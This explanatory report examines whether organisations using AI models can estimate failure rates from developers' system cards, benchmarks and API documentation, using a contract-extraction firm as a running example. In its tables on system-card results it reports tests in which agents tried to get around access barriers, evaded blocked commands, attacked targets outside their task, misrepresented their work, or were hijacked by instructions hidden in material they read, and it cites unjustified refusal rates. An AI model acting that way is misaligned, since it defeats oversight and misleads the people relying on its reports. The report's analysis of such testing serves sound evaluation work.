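# Can deployers estimate an AI model's failure rate from what its developer discloses?

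## What is a failure rate, and who needs to know it?

Most organisations that use large AI models did not build them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose language models and sell access to them, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. The company that trains the model is the developer. The organisation that uses it in its own product or process is the deployer, and the people who rely on that product are its end users. An insurer may cover the deployer's losses, and a regulator may help decide whether the deployer can use the model for that purpose. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance whose lead author works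 for an AI insurance company.

Suppose a firm uses a model through an API to extract payment terms from 20,000 supplier contracts a month, and its accounts department pays suppliers on the dates the model extracts. The firm has 200 wrong records a month if 1% of the extractions are wrong, and 1,000 if 5% are.

The firm has to decide whether to launch the system and, if it does, how much human checking to buy. Suppose a clerk's check costs $2 a contract and catches every error, while an error that slips through costs $60 on average. The expected loss on an unchecked contract is 60 cents at a 1% failure rate and $3 at 5%, so checking every contract wastes money at the lower rate and saves money at the higher one. The break-even rate is about 3.3%, so a firm that knows only that its rate is between 1% and 5% cannot tell whether checking every contract is worth the money.

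An insurer needs the same number to set a premium. The core of the pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose is severity (the cost of a failure) times probability (its likelihood per use) times exposure (the amount of use). For the firm, that comes to $12,000 a month at a 1% failure rate and $60,000 at 5%, before the insurer adds anything for uncertainty or profit. A regulator has to decide whether to permit a use and on what conditions. It would have little interest in payment terms, but it would be interested in a system that screens loan applicants. For such systems, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that operators should have to disclose more when there is a suspicious pattern of errors across groups of people.

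### An average over the work

A failure rate is the share of cases in a stated task, under a stated setup and definition of failure, in which the system fails. Some cases are harder than others, so the rate is an average. Sort the work into kinds of case, write w for the share of the work that each kind makes up and q for the chance of failure on a case of that kind, and the failure rate p is

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

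The shares add up to 1 and together form the task distribution. Software engineers have long called this distribution an "operational profile", and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies their reasoning to language models. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the same definition in terms of frequency, with p as the share of wrong responses in an endless run of inputs that appear as often as they do in real use.

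Some invented figures for two firms with the same model:

| Kind of contract | Chance of failure | Share at the first firm | Share at the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's standard form | 0.5% | 70% | 40% |
| Individually negotiated text | 3% | 25% | 40% |
| Scanned original with later amendments | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| **Failure rate** | | **2.1%** | **5.4%** |

At 20,000 contracts a month each, the first firm gets 420 wrong extractions and the second gets 1,080. Amended scans make up 5% of the first firm's contracts but cause almost half of its errors.

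The effect also occurs in real models, but its size varies widely. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the assumed mix of two reading-comprehension tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored about 91% on BoolQ and 55% on RACE-H. A simple weighted average of those scores gives a failure rate of about 13% when RACE-H questions make up a tenth of the work and about 41% when they make up nine tenths. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly on the two tests, so its result changed far less.

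*ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, comes closer to the firm's task. Six models together got 4.6% of 18,516 fields right, which sounds hopeless. Without the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file, the figure is 28.0%, and on credit agreements it is 56.3% for the models that could take in the documents. The company reports supplied 84% of the fields and not one correct answer. (Part of the trouble was format: about half of all attempts produced invalid output, and the scoring counted every field in such an output as wrong.)

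The formula also shows that a list of known flaws can't substitute for a failure rate. Zhao cites a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many as removing a hundred of those rarer faults.

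### What has to be fixed first

The failure rate p has a value only if we specify the task distribution, the configuration, the definition of failure and who applies it, and the time period.

The configuration is everything around the model that affects its output: instructions, tools, filters, surrounding software, and reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced complaints about its programming tool to three configuration changes. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the score on one evaluation by 3%. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, so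 the same model had different failure rates in different products at the same time.

The definition of failure can change the failure rate severalfold. Suppose "payment terms" means four fields: the number of days, the date they run from, any early-payment discount and the late fee. If the model gets each field wrong in 1% of contracts, the share of contracts with at least one wrong field can be anything from 1%, if the errors always occur together, to 4%, if they never do. In 20,000 contracts, that is between 200 and 800. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) counts the output for a whole document as wrong if any field is wrong. The firm must also decide how to count a blank, because a clerk can deal with a "not found" in a few minutes, while a plausible wrong date leads to a late payment.

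A person, a program or another model then has to judge each output, and this grader also makes mistakes. If the true failure rate is 1% and the grader catches every failure but also rejects 2% of correct outputs, the measured rate is close to 3%. Goh and Mueller, whose company sells error-detection software, found major errors in the supposedly correct answers of every public dataset of this type that they examined.

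A grader can be too kind as well. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested six models on 24 contracts, with payment terms among the 26 fields. For durations, their rule accepted an output if its answer matched the reference *or* the passage it cited overlapped with the one the lawyers had marked. A model could cite the right clause, give the wrong number of days, and pass. That may be reasonable for a tool that helps a lawyer find clauses. For a firm that pays on the extracted date it is the very error that matters. (The study comes from a software vendor, and the vendor's own model ranked first.)

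A failure rate describes only the period in which it was measured. Afterward, the developer may replace the model, the firm may edit the model's instructions, or the work may change while the software stays the same, as when the firm buys a competitor and inherits its old scanned contracts. Zhao recommends that any reliability claim include version numbers, a review date and a list of the changes that would require a new assessment.

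With all four included, the firm's claim might be that, from January to March, a named model version with a fixed set of instructions got at least one of the four fields wrong in 2.1% of contracts from the firm's own mix, as judged by two clerks against the signed text.

### How bad, and how many at once

Even that claim covers only frequency, which is how often the system fails. It leaves out severity, which is how much harm a failure does. Suppose one system fails on 5% of the firm's contracts, making 1,000 errors a month that cost $60 each, for a monthly loss of $60,000. Another fails on only 1%, but two of its 200 errors each send $50,000 to the wrong place, and the other 198 cost $60 each. The second system loses almost $112,000 a month, though it fails a fifth as often.

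AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, commonly have mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Failures can also become less frequent over time while the worst ones become more severe. Trout and colleagues estimate, from data they describe as noisy, that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same years, the worst cases went from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to wrongful-death lawsuits.

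An average also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. If each contract has an independent 1% chance of failure, the firm's monthly count will stay near 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A month with 250 errors would be very rare, so a clerk can plan for the workload. Suppose instead that the system works perfectly for 99 months, and in the hundredth an unannounced change spoils every extraction. The long-run failure rate is still 1%, but the firm has 20,000 errors to deal with at once.

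Most real cases fall between these extremes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models extract hazard statements from the European Chemicals Agency's web pages, ten times for each substance. On the seven substances with more than one statement, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs. All seven failures came from a single substance, which the overall rate of 10% does not show. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The difference matters financially to a deployer, who can send documents that use a known bad template to a clerk but would have to check everything to catch scattered errors.

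For an insurer, failures also cluster across customers. When a developer's model breaks, every insured firm that depends on it may have a claim on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies this loss of independence as one of two structural reasons why ordinary insurance struggles with such failures. In *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, The Decoder quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more linked claims.

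### What a deployer has to go on

A deployer that wants to know its failure rate before launch will start with what the developer has published. A developer publishes a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to report tests of its abilities, safety and limits. Evaluation reports, from the developer or an outside body, describe particular tests in more detail. API documentation covers how to call the model, which settings programmers can change and which versions are available.

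System cards grew out of a proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), they proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses and test results, so that organisations could judge whether to adopt it. The results would be broken down by groups of people and by conditions such as lighting or equipment. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

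Each of those models did one job, and a reader who needed the same job done on similar data could use the error rate on the card more or less as it was. A general-purpose language model does many jobs, and its deployers add filters, interfaces and other software that can change how it behaves. This has led to calls to document whole systems as well as their parts, as *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reports. The technical reports for models such as GPT-4 can run past 50 pages, but their length has not solved the problem.

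When published information falls short, one party to a deal may know something about quality or risk that the other cannot observe. Economists call this private information. Adverse selection occurs when such hidden differences leave the worse products or the riskier customers over-represented in a market. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss, as the firm would if it dismissed its clerks once an insurer covered wrong payments.

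With failure rates, each side has private information that the other would need to calculate p. The firm can count its own contracts to work out the shares, w, which the developer has never seen. The developer has run far more tests than any customer could and knows more about the chances of failure, q, at least for the kinds of case it has tried.

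## What do developers publish about how often their models fail?

Developers publish many numbers about failure, but few are failure rates for ordinary work. Most either come from test cases that a developer picked because they were hard, or compare a new model with an old one without giving either model's failure rate. OpenAI, at least, repeatedly warns readers not to treat its figures as rates in real use.

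Developers' current documents are mostly about danger and misuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 80 pages on whether the model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate people, and whether it could escape human control. Anthropic's card for its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, has similar headings. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of that card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), covers biological threats, autonomy, cyberattacks, safeguards, and attacks on agents through the material they read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the launch, all of them on safety.

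This emphasis is reasonable. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, which matters to far more people than a late payment does. But it means a deployer has to look for information about a model's ordinary errors in documents that developers wrote mainly for another purpose.

### Cases chosen for their difficulty

Many of the safety scores in the Astra card come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. These are conversations modelled on challenging examples from production traffic, the real requests that users and deployers send to a released model. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It gives the same warning about its simulated conversations on mental health, and similar warnings about its tests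 concerning users under 18 and dishonesty in coding tasks.

Testing this way is useful because a test can no longer show which model is better once every model scores close to 100%. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its older tests had reached that point, and it has dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions for the same reason.

The drawback is that the score covers only the hard cases. In the invented contracts example, the model failed on 20% of amended scans but only 2.1% of all contracts at the first firm. A developer that tested only amended scans would publish a failure rate almost ten times the firm's overall rate.

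Choosing cases that an older model got wrong also biases the comparison against that model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of the firm's contracts, and their failures are unrelated. The firm collects 100 contracts that the old model got wrong and gives them to both. If the old model repeats its mistakes, it fails on all 100, while the new one fails on about five. The new model appears to fail one-twentieth as often, although both have the same failure rate across all the firm's contracts.

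OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal to help with something harmful. Attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier versions of GPT, so OpenAI expected those versions to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks. That helps with one bias, but the test still relies on prompts written to defeat older models.

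### From ordinary prompts to flagged errors

The Astra card comes closest to giving a general rate of wrong answers in its section on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and counted how often Astra's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects the absolute rates to be much higher than those in production and tells readers not to use them as production rates.

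OpenAI used to publish something closer to what a deployer needs. For the GPT-5 series, it tested models on thousands of prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader that could search the web. Aigazine, a news site, reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
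| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate per response is six to seven times the rate per claim, because one response contains many claims. The table also shows that a newer model isn't always a better one, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. (Aigazine sums up the gain from GPT-5.2 as "roughly 30 to 40 percent". Of the four comparisons that one can make from its own figures, only one falls in that range.)

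None of these figures is an error rate for contracts. People ask ChatGPT about history, recipes and medicines, and a model that gets 0.8% of its claims on such topics wrong could do much better or much worse at finding a late fee in a document it is given. Still, each figure was an estimate for a stated kind of everyday traffic, so a deployer with a general question-answering product could have started from it. The hallucination section of the Astra card gives no such estimate, only the test on conversations that users had flagged.

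### The conditions behind the figures

Several other tests in the Astra card do have failure rates, and OpenAI describes the conditions for each:

| Test and cases | Configuration | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 selected attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads | Astra with safeguards on | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
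| Office software, with ambiguous requests and complex permissions | No policy on when to ask for approval | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same | Approval policy in the instructions | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Office work in which the agent meets a warning or an access error | Maximum reasoning effort, no outside safeguards | Trying to get around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
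| Office work in which a second model has blocked a command | The same | Retrying the command or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| The hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark | Maximum reasoning effort, no cyber safeguards | Attacking a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |

A supplier could attack the contracts firm by hiding an instruction in a contract for the model to read. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, ran the test in the first row, and its 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. OpenAI reports that, against its own automated attacks, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, which leaves a failure rate of 0.21%. Much of the fortyfold gap between 8.5% and 0.21% comes from the number of attempts rather than the severity of the tests.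 The firm's risk likewise increases with the number of contracts an attacker can send.

The two rows on office software show how much a failure rate can depend on the configuration. Adding instructions on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The same instructions made little difference to Astra overall. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI describes these instructions as the default for users. A deployer that writes all its own instructions may see rates closer to those in the row without them.

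OpenAI ran many of its tests on the bare model, without the filters and monitors used in deployment. Where those filters block harmful requests, the published failure rates are probably higher than the real ones. Its deception tests also leave out standard instructions that OpenAI includes in its own products to discourage deception. API customers might not have those instructions either, so the bare-model results could be more relevant to them.

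The headline result, a failure rate of zero, is also hard to interpret without a sample size. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and zero in 300 runs with a rate of up to about 1%. OpenAI's description of the test with the blocked command does not give the number of runs. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but not in its table for office software. In September it added a note to the card that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

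Small changes in the conditions can also produce different figures for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate on the planted targets as 48%, while the card gives 55.4%. The card's figure is for maximum reasoning effort, which may explain the difference.

### Scores that are not rates

Some results look like success rates but aren't. HealthBench, a set of tests for medical conversations, awards points when a response meets items on a marking scheme. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the version for clinicians, but that doesn't mean 35.3% of its answers were wrong, because a correct answer can lose points for leaving something out.

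OpenAI reports Astra's scores on four versions of HealthBench, ranging from 36.6 on Hard to 95.5 on Consensus. A hospital could therefore reach very different conclusions about how well Astra handles medical questions, depending on which version it looked at. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On the clinicians' version, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered Astra's score by 3.5 points and the score of the older GPT-5.5, which wrote longer answers, by 5.4.

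The correction is sensible, and OpenAI explains it in full. But a deployer who wants short answers, or doesn't care about length, would choose a different correction and see a different gap between the models.

Benchmark scores for general ability raise similar questions about setup. Google DeepMind explains in its methodology note, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, that its Gemini scores come from a single attempt at each question, with default settings for how the model picks its words. On small benchmarks, it averages over several trials. A single attempt suits the contracts firm, which would normally run each contract once. For competitors' models, Google DeepMind mostly used the scores their developers reported, by default at the highest reasoning setting, so a firm that plans to use a cheaper setting can't tell from those scores how well the model would perform.

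### Better than the last one

Many published results compare a model with a previous one. OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with Sol, but described the underlying rate only as very low. It also reports that Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra in a coding test, and failed ten times as often to report that its search tool was broken. Anthropic's summary of the results for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" on the previous Sonnet.

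A comparison like this helps a firm that already knows its failure rate with the old model and has reason to think the improvement carries over. If the old model produced 400 wrong records a month, the firm could expect 200 from a new model that fails half as often. A firm without a starting figure learns only that the new model is better than the old one.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for one of its smaller and cheaper models, reports its automated safety tests entirely as changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash:

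| Test | Change in percentage points | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of text responses | −0.4 | Better |
| Safety across languages | +5.4 | Worse |
| Safety of responses to images | 0.0 | Same |
| Objective tone | +0.2 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Worse |

Google DeepMind describes the result across languages as a slight regression, but a reader can't judge that without the starting level. A rise from 1% to 6.4% would make unsafe responses more than six times as common, while a rise from 40% to 45.4% would make them about an eighth more common. Google DeepMind says its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms by the automated grader or not egregious. This implies that the grader makes enough mistakes to obscure changes of this size. The company also cautions that the new results are not directly comparable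 with those in earlier cards because it has since improved the tests. A reader therefore can't work out the levels by adding up the changes.

The same card has only one sentence on ordinary errors, which warns that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.) It doesn't give a rate or indicate which tasks are worst affected. For more on known limitations, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's card *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which has the same sentence about hallucinations. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* also has that sentence and refers readers to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* for further limitations.

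These references keep model cards shorter, and if a new model is a modest revision of an old one, most of what its developer knew about the old one probably still applies. But a limitation may have shrunk or grown between the two models, and a deployer can't learn which from the reference. New models also follow quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists four in three and a half months, from Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September.

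### One name, several configurations

A published result describes the system the developer tested, which can differ from what a customer gets under a similar name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, which is open to everyone, has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version, in which only organisations Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

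The safeguards can change which model answers. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the system automatically sends many queries on those two subjects to less capable models if a safeguard flags them. This would affect few of the firm's supplier contracts, but some may well be with laboratories or security consultants. If a safeguard flagged those contracts, a less capable model would extract their terms, and its errors would count towards the firm's failure rate for Fable.

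Developers also make mistakes about their own configurations and correct them. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". A deployer who had copied the original effort level would have paid for more reasoning and got a worse result on that test. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Earlier that month it had removed a chart it thought was confusing, and it later added results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within what its users want and allow.

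These public corrections are much better than silent ones, but anyone who relies on a figure should keep a dated copy of the card. The figures for older models can also change. OpenAI notes that its comparison columns may reflect later versions of those models than the ones it tested at their launch.

### What the API documentation adds

API documentation is more practical than a system card and sometimes describes a model's misbehavior more frankly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* is arranged by symptom, with separate sections on agents that stop before the work is done and simple requests that take too long. It also has sections on refusals and on instructions written for earlier models, which suggests that a firm shouldn't assume its old instructions will work as well with a new version. This guidance helps a deployer reduce failures, but the deployer still has to run some contracts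 through the model to learn how often it stops halfway.

Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, warns more generally that models can be overconfident or misread context in unusual cases that are poorly represented in their training data. A firm that handles scanned contracts with later amendments might reasonably suspect that these are such cases. But Google Cloud doesn't specify which cases are poorly represented, and a kind of contract that looks odd to a clerk may be common in the training data.

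Documentation also covers four technical matters that affect reliability without settling whether answers are right:

- **Version pinning.** An API may let a customer request a fixed version of a model by name, or use a general name that moves to newer versions. Pinning protects the firm from an unannounced change of model. It doesn't necessarily freeze filters, routing and other software on the developer's side, and it ends when the developer retires the version.
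- **Structured output.** This feature makes the model reply in a format that the customer specifies, such as a record with four named fields. It is aimed at the kind of invalid output that pulled down the scores in *ExtractBench*. A record can still be perfectly valid and contain the wrong due date.
- **Long inputs.** Google DeepMind lists a limit of up to 1 million tokens (words or parts of words) for what Gemini 3.8 Flash can take in, and 64,000 for what it can write. Almost any contract would fit. Whether the model notices an amendment on page 280 is a matter of accuracy, and the limit is silent on that.
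- **Uptime.** Status pages record outages, in which requests get an error or no answer. The firm's software can detect these and try again. It cannot detect a plausible wrong date, so a service could be available for the whole month and still return 1,000 wrong records.

When a developer retires a version, it may make customers a promise about quality that no model card supports. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is NOT an adequate replacement*, quotes an email in which Google urged users of Gemini 2.5 Flash to move to a newer model and promised "zero drop in output quality". The customer who wrote the post disagreed, based on their own main uses. One complaint is weak evidence about the model, but the email is more telling, because no developer can know that quality will hold for every customer's task, and Google didn't specify any tasks.

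### How much developers disclose overall

The most systematic attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score large developers each year. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The score for disclosing risks was 32%.

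Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Developers also score points for disclosing information whether or not it is what a particular deployer needs. A company could earn full marks for publishing its evaluations even if every one of them used deliberately difficult cases. But the researchers did find that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release, and figures on ordinary failures would have to come from that use.

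For the firm with 20,000 contracts a month, the documents described here compare with its needs as follows:

| What the firm needs | What developers publish |
|---|---|
| The chance of an error on each kind of contract | Errors in ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged (OpenAI); a general mention of hallucinations (Google DeepMind) |
| The share of each kind in its own work | Nothing, since only the firm can count its contracts |
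| Results for its own instructions, effort level and filters | Results for the developer's setup, often at maximum effort and without safeguards (OpenAI) |
| A count of contracts with at least one of four fields wrong | Counts of unsafe responses, unintended actions and factual errors, and points on a marking scheme (OpenAI) |
| The grader's own error rate | A remark that most flagged losses were false alarms or not egregious (Google DeepMind) |
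| A margin of error | 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (OpenAI) |
| The cost of a typical error and of the worst ones | Severity levels for misbehaviour by coding agents (OpenAI) |
| Notice that its failure rate has changed | Corrections to cards (Anthropic) and guides to new behaviour (Anthropic) |

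## Can a published score be turned into an error rate for a different task?

A deployer can turn a published score into an error rate for its own task only by adding facts about how the two tasks differ, or assumptions in place of those facts. Suppose a developer reports that its model extracted payment terms correctly from 480 of the 500 contracts in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. That is an error rate of 4%. The firm with 20,000 contracts a month wants to know whether to expect 800 wrong records a month.

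### What the interval covers

Another 500 contracts of the same sort might have produced 15 errors or 26, and a 95% interval accounts for this kind of chance variation. Here the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.1%, or from 500 to 1,220 wrong records a month. If the true rate were 2.5%, a benchmark of this size would give 20 or more errors only about one time in 40, and if it were 6.1%, 20 or fewer would be about as rare. The firm's break-even rate for checking every contract, 3.3%, lies inside this interval.

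A benchmark ten times as large, with 200 errors in 5,000, would narrow the interval to between 3.5% and 4.6%. Many well-known benchmarks are smaller than 500, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Eight errors in 198 give an interval of about 1.8% to 7.8%. The five other models in OpenAI's table have failure rates between 4.7% and 7.4%, all inside that interval. (A question-by-question comparison could separate the models better, because they all faced the same questions, but the table has only totals.)

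The calculation also treats each case as an independent trial. If the benchmark's 500 cases were ten questions about each of 50 contracts, one bad scan could cause ten errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same contract, the 500 cases would carry about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the interval would be nearly twice as wide.

Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for sampling error on the benchmark, not for differences between the benchmark's contracts and the firm's. It would be just as narrow if the benchmark's contracts were all in English and the firm's were all in Finnish.

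### A different mix of cases

Suppose 400 of the benchmark's contracts are easy and the model gets 4 of them wrong (1%), while 100 are hard and it gets 16 wrong (16%). The firm's own work is 60% hard. It can keep the benchmark's failure rate for each kind of contract, q, and put in its own shares, w:

p = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ = 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 16% = 10%

That is 2,000 wrong records a month instead of 800, from the same model with the same published results. This calculation is called reweighting, and a deployer can also do it error by error. Hard contracts make up 20% of the benchmark but 60% of the firm's work, so each hard error counts three times. Easy contracts make up 80% of the benchmark but 40% of the work, so each easy error counts half. The 20 errors then count as 50, and 50 in 500 is 10%.

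The new estimate is less certain than the old one because it depends mostly on the 100 hard contracts. Its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 14%.

Reweighting assumes that each category of case fails at the same rate in both places, which may be false if a category mixes easier and harder cases. Suppose 90 of the benchmark's 100 hard contracts are clean scans, with 9 errors, and 10 are faded scans, with 7 errors. If half of the firm's hard contracts are faded, its failure rate on hard contracts is 40%, compared with 16% on the benchmark, and its overall rate is 24.4%. The firm counted its hard contracts correctly and used the right formula, but its estimate is less than half the true rate because faded scans make up a larger share of its hard contracts than of the benchmark's.

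The method also needs results for each kind of case. If the developer publishes only the total of 20 errors, the firm's rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors were on easy contracts, to 12%, if all were on hard ones, even when the firm knows the benchmark's mix.

Some developers do publish useful breakdowns. OpenAI reports an overall rate of 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces, along with a separate rate for each type of unintended outcome, such as 38.0% for unauthorised transactions and 0.8% for service disruptions. For a company whose agent mostly makes purchases, 38.0% is a better starting point than the average. However, OpenAI deliberately built hazards into these tasks, so reweighting the results gives a failure rate for purchasing under those hazards, not for ordinary purchasing.

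### Contracts unlike anything in the benchmark

Reweighting the benchmark results can't account for kinds of cases the benchmark doesn't contain. Suppose 30% of the firm's contracts resemble the benchmark and the other 70% are different, such as handwritten amendments or contracts in other languages. If the firm accepts the 4% error rate for the first group and assumes nothing about the second, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.2% (0.3 × 4%), if the model gets every contract in the second group right, to 71.2% (1.2% + 70%), if it gets every one wrong.

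The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, called partial identification, from the late 1980s onwards. An early use was for surveys in which some people don't answer. The analyst works out every result compatible with the data, without guessing what the missing people would have said, and then shows how each added assumption narrows the range.

A bigger benchmark would barely help the firm here. Sampling error adds about one percentage point to the width of the range, and the unlike contracts account for the other 70. Assumptions about those contracts do far more:

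| Assumption about the other 70% of contracts | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Wrong records a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 71.2% | 240 to 14,240 |
| They fail at least as often as the benchmark's | 4% | 71.2% | 800 to 14,240 |
| They also fail no more often than the benchmark's hard contracts (16%) | 4% | 12.4% | 800 to 2,480 |
| They fail exactly as often as the benchmark's | 4% | 4% | 800 |

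Readers who apply a published score directly to new work are making the assumption in the last row, usually without noticing. Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, and of the assumptions in the table, the firm has the least reason to believe that one.

Even a wide range of possible failure rates can be enough to make a decision. If the firm is confident only that its unusual contracts are no easier than the benchmark's, its failure rate is at least 4%, leaving sampling error aside. That is above the break-even rate of 3.3%, so the firm should check everything, even if it can't tell whether the true rate is 5% or 50%.

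The deployer could also let the model handle only the 30% of contracts that resemble the benchmark's and send the rest to clerks. Limiting the model's work to what the evidence covers is often easier than gathering evidence for all of the work. In this example it wouldn't save money, because the model still fails on the familiar contracts too often to leave its work unchecked, but it would if the benchmark failure rate were 2%.

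The worst case is possible, since the six models in *ExtractBench* got every field of the company reports wrong. It is also difficult to decide which contracts "resemble" a benchmark, because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) found that one small model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had failure rates of 9.5%, 38.2%, 40.9% and 86.7% on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning. They also found that a benchmark of medical calculations mostly tested whether a model could pick out the relevant details from the text it was given. A firm choosing among contract benchmarks should therefore read the test cases as well as the title.

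### The same model in a different setup

So far we have assumed that the firm uses the model exactly as the developer tested it. The firm's configuration will probably differ, and converting a score from one configuration to another requires separate evidence.

The simulated workplaces show why a single correction factor won't do. OpenAI tested four models with and without its approval policy:

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
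|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 12% |

The policy cut Astra's rate by about an eighth, though a deployer that had measured its effect on the three older models might reasonably have expected a cut of more than half. Among the older models, Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it, so a ranking can also depend on the configuration, at least when the models are close.

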